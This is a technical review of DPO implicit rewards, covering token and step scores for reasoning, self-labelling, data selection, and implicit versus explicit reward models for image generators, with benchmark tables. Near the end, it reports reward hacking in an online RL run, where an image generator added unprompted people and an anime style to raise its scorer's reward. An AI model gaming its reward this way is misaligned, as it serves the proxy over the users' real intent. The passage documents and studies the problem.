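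$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage over the value of the text so far. When the terms are added up, the values of all the intermediate texts cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the bare prompt, which is $\beta \log Z(c)$. The same holds for a diffusion model if each denoising step counts as a token. In D3PO, these values don't cancel because it applies the loss to one step at a time.

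Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, and the reference model gets each step right half the time. The reward is 2 if both steps are right and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 1.

| First step | Second step | Reward | Log-ratio of first step | Log-ratio of second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | +0.48 | +0.57 | +1.05 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | +0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

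The two failed answers have the same total score, but in each the negative score falls on the step with the mistake. A correct second step after a wrong first step scores zero, because the answer can no longer earn a reward.

These are the log-ratios of the optimal policy, and real preference data may not determine them. If the dataset only compares the first answer with the second, the log-ratio of their shared first step cancels, so the loss does not constrain it.

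The evidence that DPO learns useful token scores is limited. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and inserted errors into a few correct ones. In one post, the writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. When they changed the summary to say "250k" and "management position", the wrong tokens got low scores and the other tokens' scores hardly changed. They describe this result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

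Their theory also implies that searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy is equivalent to searching for the text with the highest reward after the KL penalty. They tested this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. A PPO model also improved with two candidates and got worse with more, so the benefit isn't specific to DPO.

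### Rewards for reasoning steps

Token scores would be most valuable for long chains of reasoning, where a single verdict on the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, but it usually needs step-by-step labels, which are expensive. Yuan and colleagues proposed an implicit version that only needs to know whether the final answer was right. With $o = 1$ for a right answer and $o = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

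$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, o \log \sigma(\hat r_\phi(c, y)) + (1-o) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r_\phi(c, y))\big) \big].$$

After training, the score of a step is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, uses these scores as rewards and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers.

The loss is computed on one answer at a time, so there is no second answer to cancel the constant $\beta \log Z(c)$. This causes trouble on easy problems. If the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time, training can multiply the total probability of right answers by at most 1.11. When $\beta$ is 1, the right answers then can't all score above 0.105, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of only 53%.

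Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, make the more general objection that training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios, but the method uses them separately. A two-step answer with a total of 2 has the same loss whether its steps score 1 and 1 or 3 and −1. The step scores may therefore reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany right answers.

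Their alternative trains the score of every prefix, meaning the answer up to some token $t$:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})}$$

Each prefix gets the label of the finished answer. This doesn't require every step of a correct answer to be right, because the score is trained to estimate how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct answer. If 70% of the answers that continue from a prefix are correct, 70% of its labels are positive.

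The table compares the methods on two tasks. Locating errors means finding the mistaken step in a ProcessBench solution, measured by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Choosing answers means picking one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a maths problem, measured by how often the chosen solution is correct. Q-RM is an explicit reward model.

| Reward | Locating errors, Qwen3-0.6B | Locating errors, Qwen3-8B | Choosing answers, Qwen3-0.6B | Choosing answers, Qwen3-8B |
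|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| Final-answer labels | 25.4 | 42.2 | 25.1% | 46.7% |
| Prefix values | 39.1 | 45.6 | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.1% | 47.3% |

Prefix training helps much more with locating errors than with choosing whole answers, as expected if the objection is correct. But the ProcessBench solutions also differ in format from the training data, while the solutions in the whole-answer task came from the same model as the training data. The older rewards may therefore have failed on ProcessBench partly because the format was unfamiliar.

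Reinforcement learning can do worse with poor step scores than with none. With Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO averaged 14.5% accuracy on five maths benchmarks when rewarded only for right final answers. Adding step scores from DPO lowered this to 14.0%, and scores trained on final-answer labels lowered it to 13.3%. Prefix values raised it to 16.3%. PRIME reached 15.2%, but with both Llama models tested, it did slightly worse than GRPO without step scores.

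A log-ratio is available for every token the model could have generated, so Gao and colleagues also trained on likely tokens that it did not generate. This raised the accuracy from 16.3% to 16.7%. The reward model needed careful updating during training. Its accuracy fell towards chance without corrections for problems on which almost all answers were right or almost all were wrong. One of these corrections adds a prompt's log-odds of success to the score, in place of the missing constant.

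Even with prefix training, a single token's score barely predicts whether a solution will succeed. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in partial solutions and completed each solution once. The token's score had a correlation of 0.02 with success. One completion is a noisy measure, but the score of the whole prefix still ranked a successful case above a failed one 64% of the time. The method also has its own mismatch, since it trains the average $\bar v_t$ but rewards each token by its own log-ratio. If the average stays at 0.5, every new token gets a reward of about 0.5, even though the solution has become no more promising.

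### Labelling a model's own answers

Scoring whole answers is a safer use of the implicit reward, since DPO trains those scores. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a method called DICE. A DPO-trained model writes several answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become a new preference pair. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, using its current version as the new reference model, and the process repeats.

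It isn't obvious why this should help, because the new pairs contain no new judgements. In an ideal round, where the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities and training reaches the optimum, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_\theta \exp\big(\hat r_\theta/\beta\big) = \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}.$$

Halving $\beta$ in the first round would have produced the same policy. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, A's probability rises from 0.784 to 0.919. Any error in the implicit reward doubles as well. A real round can help further because it trains on the model's current answers, which the original pairs may not cover.

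A preference for longer responses is one error that grows in this way. In the first round, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.023 from the reward for each character, a value they chose to make the average lengths nearly equal. This left the winners 21 characters shorter than the losers on average. The researchers also mixed original preference pairs into each round to limit the damage from wrong labels.

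On AlpacaEval 2, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for a Zephyr-based model and 9.4 points for a Llama 3-based one. After the first round, its only outside feedback comes from the original UltraFeedback pairs, which it reuses. Chen and colleagues describe the results as competitive with those from explicit reward models trained on the same data. However, Lin and colleagues got a better policy with labels from an explicit reward model, as one would expect given that the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately.

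### Choosing which pairs to train on

The implicit reward can also help developers train on fewer pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use an existing DPO model and its reference model to compute the reward gap (the winner's reward minus the loser's) for every pair in a dataset. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train other models on them.

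They argue that DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs with a small gap, so the model learns more from them. But that weight depends on the gap under the model being trained, which is zero for every pair at the start, whereas the selection uses gaps from another, existing model. The method also treats negative gaps as the smallest, so it first selects pairs that the existing model ranks in the opposite order to their labels, including mislabelled ones.

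Even so, the selected pairs worked better than random ones. The table gives the accuracy of explicit reward models on RewardBench and the length-corrected win rates of DPO policies on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected / random / all pairs | DPO policy: selected / random / all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
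| UltraFeedback | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

For DPO, training on the selected tenth of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, or better. Much of this comes from redundancy in the datasets, since a random tenth also came close to the full set and beat it on Skywork. Reward models were still more accurate when trained on the full dataset on three of the four. The largest drop in accuracy was in reasoning on Skywork, from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random tenth scored 63.4%, so the drop probably comes from using less data.

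### Steering an image generator

With images, the implicit reward can influence the output without any change to the generator's weights. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapt a standard sampling technique. Classifier-free guidance predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference to make the image follow the prompt more closely. Their method, Preference-Guided Diffusion (PGD), does the same with a base model and a DPO-trained copy:

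$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}})$$

A weight $w$ of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the DPO model. Larger values go beyond what DPO learned.

The difference between the two predictions is, up to a known factor, the gradient of the implicit reward. A noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the noisy image's log-density, with a negative sign, so if both networks predict perfectly,

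$$\nabla_{x_t}\, \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{DPO}}(x_t \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid c)} = -\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}}\big).$$

This gradient is with respect to the image, not the network's weights. The sampler removes the predicted noise, so adding the difference to the prediction moves the image towards a higher implicit reward. The reward has to be estimated, but computing its gradient takes only one pass through each network.

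At $w = 2$, the formula appears to approximate the squared ratio that an ideal round of self-labelling would produce. The match is not exact, because squaring the ratio for finished images and then adding noise is not the same as squaring it for noisy images. Proxy tuning, a similar technique for language models, multiplies a base model's token probabilities by a power of the ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to its reference model's.

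A second version, contrastive PGD, replaces the DPO loss with the ordinary denoising loss. It fine-tunes one model on winning images and another on losing ones, then adds the weighted difference between their predictions, $w(\epsilon_{\text{win}} - \epsilon_{\text{lose}})$, to the base model's prediction. The steering then follows the gradient of the log-odds that an image is a winner rather than a loser. The table gives win rates against the base model, averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts.

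| Generator | Without guidance | PGD | Contrastive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| SDXL trained with DPO | 65.2% | 74.8% | 71.2% |
| SDXL trained with SPO | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50.0% | 63.7% | 68.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with DPO | 63.8% | 66.1% | 71.6% |

On SDXL, guiding the base model with PGD worked better than using the released DPO model, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it only matched the DPO model. Guidance also improved generators that had already gone through preference training. Scores rose until the guidance weight reached about 6 and then fell, and the images became less natural as the weight increased.

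PGD doubles the sampling time because it runs two networks at every step. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues also approximated guidance with a single network by moving the base model's weights along the line towards the DPO model's. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, this merged SDXL model averaged 76.9%, compared with 69.4% for PGD. Much of the benefit may therefore come from going further in the direction that DPO training started, whether during sampling or in the weights.

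## Do image models do better with an implicit or an explicit reward?

Explicit rewards are better at ranking images. The best ones pick the preferred image of a pair about 72% to 75% of the time across several test sets, while the diffusion models' implicit rewards measured so far range from chance level to 60%. It is less clear which kind of reward produces better images. Diffusion-DPO improves a generator even though its implicit reward ranks pairs at about chance level, and several of the methods that beat it use an explicit scorer to choose the training pairs for a DPO loss.

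### Better images from a reward that ranks at chance

Kang and colleagues tested implicit rewards on 5,000 random pairs from the validation set of the later Pick-a-Pic release. They measured accuracy as how often the winner's timestep-wise reward was higher than the loser's. The table compares these accuracies with the same models' win rates, averaged over five automatic scorers, against untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

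| Training | Implicit reward accuracy | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, as released | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Diffusion-KTO, as released | 50.7% | 76.5% |
| SFT on winners | 50.7% | 76.8% |
| DSPO | 51.3% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 60.1% | 78.8% |

With 5,000 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of 0.7 points, so 48.3% is about 2.5 standard errors below chance. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a prompt, so the result is weak evidence that the released model ranks images backwards. The other three standard methods are within two standard errors of 50%.

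The 60.1% accuracy is for the version with a moving reference model and reweighted timesteps. Kang and colleagues also retrained plain Diffusion-DPO, which had an average win rate of 69.4%, but they don't report its ranking accuracy. Some of the 12-point difference in accuracy may therefore come from the training run rather than their changes. They also don't say how they drew the timesteps, or whether they compared their policy with the original model or with the last reference copy.

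Noise in the estimate could make an implicit reward seem worse at ranking than it is. Suppose the reward would rank 70% of pairs correctly if averaged over endless noise draws, but the gap within each pair is only a tenth of the standard deviation of a single-draw estimate of that gap. One draw per pair would then give an accuracy of 51.6%, and the average of 100 draws would give 63.7%. Measuring accuracy with different numbers of draws would show how much the noise lowers it.

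The SFT result points to a more basic explanation. Fine-tuning on winners never shows the model a losing image, and many Pick-a-Pic images of both kinds come from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Learning to denoise the winners probably improves denoising of the losers about as much, so both rewards rise and the ranking stays at chance. The model's own images still improve because the sampler applies the learned change at each of its 50 steps. A policy can produce better images just by moving away from its own usual faults, but ranking a pair requires it to tell apart two images that may both be better than anything it used to make.

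### Explicit rewards built on diffusion networks

Several groups have attached a scoring head to a diffusion network and trained it on preference pairs. The resulting explicit rewards rank images much better than the implicit reward does, so the implicit reward's poor ranking does not mean that the network lacks the necessary information.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, introduced the Latent Reward Model (LRM). It adds noise to an image's latent, passes it through the generator's denoising network, and compares the resulting features with those of the prompt:

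$$S(c, x_t) = \tau\,\frac{\langle V(x_t),\, T(c)\rangle}{\|V(x_t)\|\,\|T(c)\|}$$

$V$ and $T$ are the image and text vectors, and $\tau$ sets the scale. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss at random timesteps. This assumes that the winner is still better after noise is added to both images, which can fail if it won because of fine details that the noise destroys. The researchers therefore kept only the roughly 170,000 of 512,000 decided Pick-a-Pic pairs in which the winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser and looked at most slightly worse, according to automatic scorers.

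Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, deal with the noise in the loss instead. Their scorer, DiNa-LRM, starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trains on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3. It replaces Bradley-Terry with a Thurstone model, which treats each image's perceived quality as its reward plus Gaussian noise:

$$P(x_t^w \succ x_t^l \mid c) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x_t^w, t, c) - r(x_t^l, t, c)}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

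Here $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a reward gap of 1, the model predicts an 89% preference at $t = 0.4$ but only 73% at $t = 0.8$, so its predictions are less certain for noisier images. Making this uncertainty depend on the noise level raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%.

A third scorer, the Diffusion-based Reward Model (DRM), also starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed its last three layers, added a small scoring network, and trained the whole model on 1.4 million pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares the three scorers with PickScore and HPSv3, which uses Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model.

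| Scorer | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 62.7% | 79.4% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| HPSv3 | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| LRM (SDXL) | 60.4% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 61.6% | – |
| DiNa-LRM | 60.3% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.4% | – |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 61.8% | 84.3% | 74.9% | 69.0% | – |
| DRM | 64.1% | 82.2% | 74.0% | – | 73.4% |

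Except in the DRM row, the first four columns come from tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues. On these four sets, HPSv3 averages 74.8%, DiNa-LRM 71.5%, and LRM 61.7%. DiNa-LRM reaches 72.5% when it combines the network's features at three noise levels before computing one score.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 60.1% for the implicit reward. Random guessing scores 56.8% on the original Pick-a-Pic test because of its rule for ties, but 50% on Kang and colleagues' pairs. Most scorers also do best on data like the data they were trained on. HPSv3, DiNa-LRM and DRM all trained on HPDv3, and DRM also trained on parts of the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic data. GenAI-Bench is not among their listed training sources, and there PickScore beats DiNa-LRM and is only a point behind HPSv3, even though it dates from 2023.

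An explicit reward can also rank at nearly chance level, as LRM does on HPDv3. Liu, Yang and colleagues got an average of 71.6% with DiNa-LRM, which is built on the same network, SDXL, so the network does not explain LRM's result. They used more training data, including images from newer generators. With a bigger network, the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, the average was no higher, at 69.9%.

Pre-training on image generation clearly helps. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained DRM from random weights, it reached 63.0% on HPDv3 after three passes through the data, compared with 71.9% after one pass from the pre-trained weights. They also claim that a diffusion network is a more efficient basis for a reward than a vision-language model, because DRM easily beats a 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3. But that version is a weak baseline, since CLIP was more accurate on three of the four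 datasets in tests by Ma and colleagues, who built it.

The explicit scorers work on quite noisy images. DRM's accuracy on HPDv3 is 74.0% for clean images, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750. Scores also depend little on which noise is drawn. Liu, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times each with new noise, and DiNa-LRM's choices differed from its majority choice for the pair an average of 2.3% of the time at $t = 0.4$ and 6.3% at $t = 0.8$. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) attaches scoring heads to a frozen FLUX.1-dev and reports an average accuracy of 70.0% at $t = 0.8$ on the same four datasets. Images at the noisiest timesteps, where the implicit reward is smallest, therefore still contain plenty of information about which image people prefer.

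For language models, researchers have trained both kinds of reward from the same network on the same pairs, and the two usually differed by a few points on unfamiliar answers. None of these image studies makes that comparison. The closest match to Kang and colleagues' policy is LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which averages 61.6% on the four datasets above. Much of the gap between 60% and 75% may therefore come from newer networks and better data rather than the type of reward.

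### How far to trust the win rates

Kang and colleagues' method has the highest average win rate in their tests, but its lead over SFT depends on one scorer.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 80.4% | 72.0% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| SFT on winners | 80.0% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
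| Kang and colleagues' method | 90.0% | 83.8% | 64.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 78.8% |

Without PickScore, the averages are 76.0% for SFT and 76.1% for their method, so the lead almost disappears. Their method, again without PickScore, leads by 4.0 points on PartiPrompts and trails by 1.9 on the HPDv2 prompts. They chose the limit on the reference model's drift by testing three values on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The other two values gave averages of 74.8% and 71.5%, both below SFT.

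PickScore is a poor metric here because it was trained on data from the same source as the policies, Pick-a-Pic. If Pick-a-Pic users liked saturated colours more than most people do, a policy trained on their choices would learn to saturate its images, and PickScore would score those images higher. A high PickScore win rate shows that the policy has learned the preferences in the dataset, which is not quite the same as making images that other people prefer.

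The scorers' rankings also often differ from individual human choices. Zhang, Da and colleagues found that nearly half of Pick-a-Pic's winning images have a lower aesthetic score than the images they beat, and about 40% have a lower CLIP score. More than 70% of winners score lower on at least one of the two. The aesthetic scorer gets 56.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test, the same as random guessing, yet it makes up a fifth of Kang and colleagues' average.

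Scorers do better when they compare whole generators. Ma and colleagues found these rank correlations between each scorer's ranking of generators and the human ranking: 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward, 0.76 for the aesthetic scorer and 0.30 for CLIP. But the generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX.1-dev, and telling those apart is much easier than comparing two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

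Human evaluations are a better test, but Kang and colleagues did not run any. Wu and colleagues report that Diffusion-DRO outperformed earlier methods both on automatic measures and in human evaluations.

The choice of explicit scorer also visibly affects the images. Ma and colleagues used each scorer to choose the best of four generators for a prompt, then to repeatedly pick the best image as the starting point for a new batch. In a study with 100 images, people preferred images chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. Images chosen with PickScore tended to be oversaturated.

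### Using an explicit reward to train the generator

Zhang, Da and colleagues use LRM in a method called Latent Preference Optimization (LPO). It follows SPO's procedure, with four candidates at each of 20 denoising steps, but LRM picks the winner and the loser, and training skips pairs whose scores are too close. LPO therefore uses an explicit reward to choose the pairs, while its loss is still computed from the policy's log-ratios.

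| Generator and training | PickScore | GenEval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 20.56 | 42.6 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 43.8 | 240 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 40.5 | 80 |
| LPO | 21.69 | 48.4 | 23 |
| SDXL, untrained | 21.65 | 49.4 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 57.8 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 22.70 | 50.5 | 234 |
| LPO | 22.86 | 59.3 | 92 |

GenEval is the more independent measure, since LRM and PickScore were both trained on Pick-a-Pic. LPO also scores highest on GenEval, although its advantage over Diffusion-DPO on SDXL is small.

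LPO's 23 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5 include 15 spent training the reward model. DPO was meant to save the compute needed to train a separate reward model, but here LPO used a tenth as many GPU-hours as DPO. The explicit reward doesn't account for all of that saving, because InPO also cut training to under 60 GPU-hours without one.

Most of LPO's gain comes from the noisiest steps. Training only on timesteps 750 to 950 gave a PickScore of 21.54, almost as high as training on all timesteps, while using only timesteps 0 to 700 gave 21.02. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that Diffusion-DPO receives little signal from the noisiest steps. LPO's results also suggest that a reward can be useful in training without being very accurate. LRM's accuracy averages only about 62% on the datasets above, but LPO uses it to compare candidates that share a starting point and skips those with similar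 scores.

### Online reinforcement learning

Another option is to drop the DPO loss and train directly on an explicit reward. In the older results that Zhang, Da and colleagues collected for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the reinforcement learning method DDPO was about level with Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (21.06 against 20.99) but scored much lower on ImageReward (0.08 against 0.30).

Flow-GRPO is a newer method that brings GRPO to flow-matching models by adding noise to the sampler. Each image's advantage is its distance from the average reward for the prompt, in standard deviations:

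$$\hat A_i = \frac{R(x_0^i, c) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Flow-GRPO training makes every denoising step of an above-average image more likely and every step of a below-average image less likely. It limits the size of each update and adds a KL penalty. Like Diffusion-DPO, Flow-GRPO applies a single judgment of the image to all its steps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues changed this with Step-GRPO, which uses DRM to compare several candidates at each step. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three different rewards.

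| Reward and method | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.95 | 16.76 | 1.01 |
| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | 9.64 | 16.94 | 1.14 |
| HPSv3, Flow-GRPO | 9.71 | 16.90 | 1.15 |
| DRM, Flow-GRPO | 10.07 | 16.95 | 1.14 |
| DRM, Step-GRPO | 10.28 | 17.04 | 1.17 |

The PickScore values are on a different scale from those in other studies, so they are comparable only with one another. Training on DRM raised the HPSv3 score more than training on HPSv3 did, although HPSv3 is the more accurate ranker on all three datasets from outside Pick-a-Pic. The most accurate ranker is therefore not always the best one to train on. Step-GRPO reached a given reward in less than a third of Flow-GRPO's GPU time.

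The study did not train a policy with DPO or use human judges, so it does not show whether Flow-GRPO would beat DPO. Tong and colleagues did compare DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, a token-based generator. They found that DPO did better on familiar kinds of prompts and GRPO did better on unfamiliar ones.

Online training needs many new images. In a run by Liu, Yang and colleagues, each update used 18 images for each of 32 prompts, or about 450,000 images by update 780. The scorer has to judge all of them, so the memory and computation it uses matter. A separate test used ImageReward's training method, which passes a gradient from the scorer into the generator. In that test, DiNa-LRM needed half as much memory as HPSv3 and 71% less computation for scoring, because it works on latents and doesn't decode the image.

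The same long run also led to reward hacking. PickScore, which was not used in training, at first rose with the DiNa-LRM score but later levelled off or fell. By update 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and drifting towards an anime style when the prompt did not specify a photograph. Liu, Yang and colleagues say that a KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delay reward hacking. They also recommend combining DiNa-LRM with a scorer that measures how well the image matches the prompt, because DiNa-LRM tends to score an attractive image above one that follows the prompt more closely.

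Diffusion-DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but the policy can still overfit the fixed set of preference pairs. Lamba and colleagues point out that DPO relies on the same kind of human comparisons as an explicit reward model, so it also inherits the biases in those comparisons.

### Combining the two

Developers of large image models have used both approaches. The Stable Diffusion 3 team applied Diffusion-DPO, and Liu, Yang and colleagues report that DPO, GRPO and training on reward gradients have all produced strong results on large generators.

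Research increasingly combines the two kinds of reward. LPO uses LRM to choose its pairs, PNAPO and Flow-DPO use explicit scorers to label theirs, and Wang and colleagues use PickScore in Diffusion LAIR to set a target for each image's implicit reward. The practical reason is that human preference data soon becomes outdated. Pick-a-Pic's images come from generators that newer models have long surpassed, and a scorer can label a new model's images without more human annotation. But the policy then also learns the scorer's mistakes, which DPO on human pairs would avoid.
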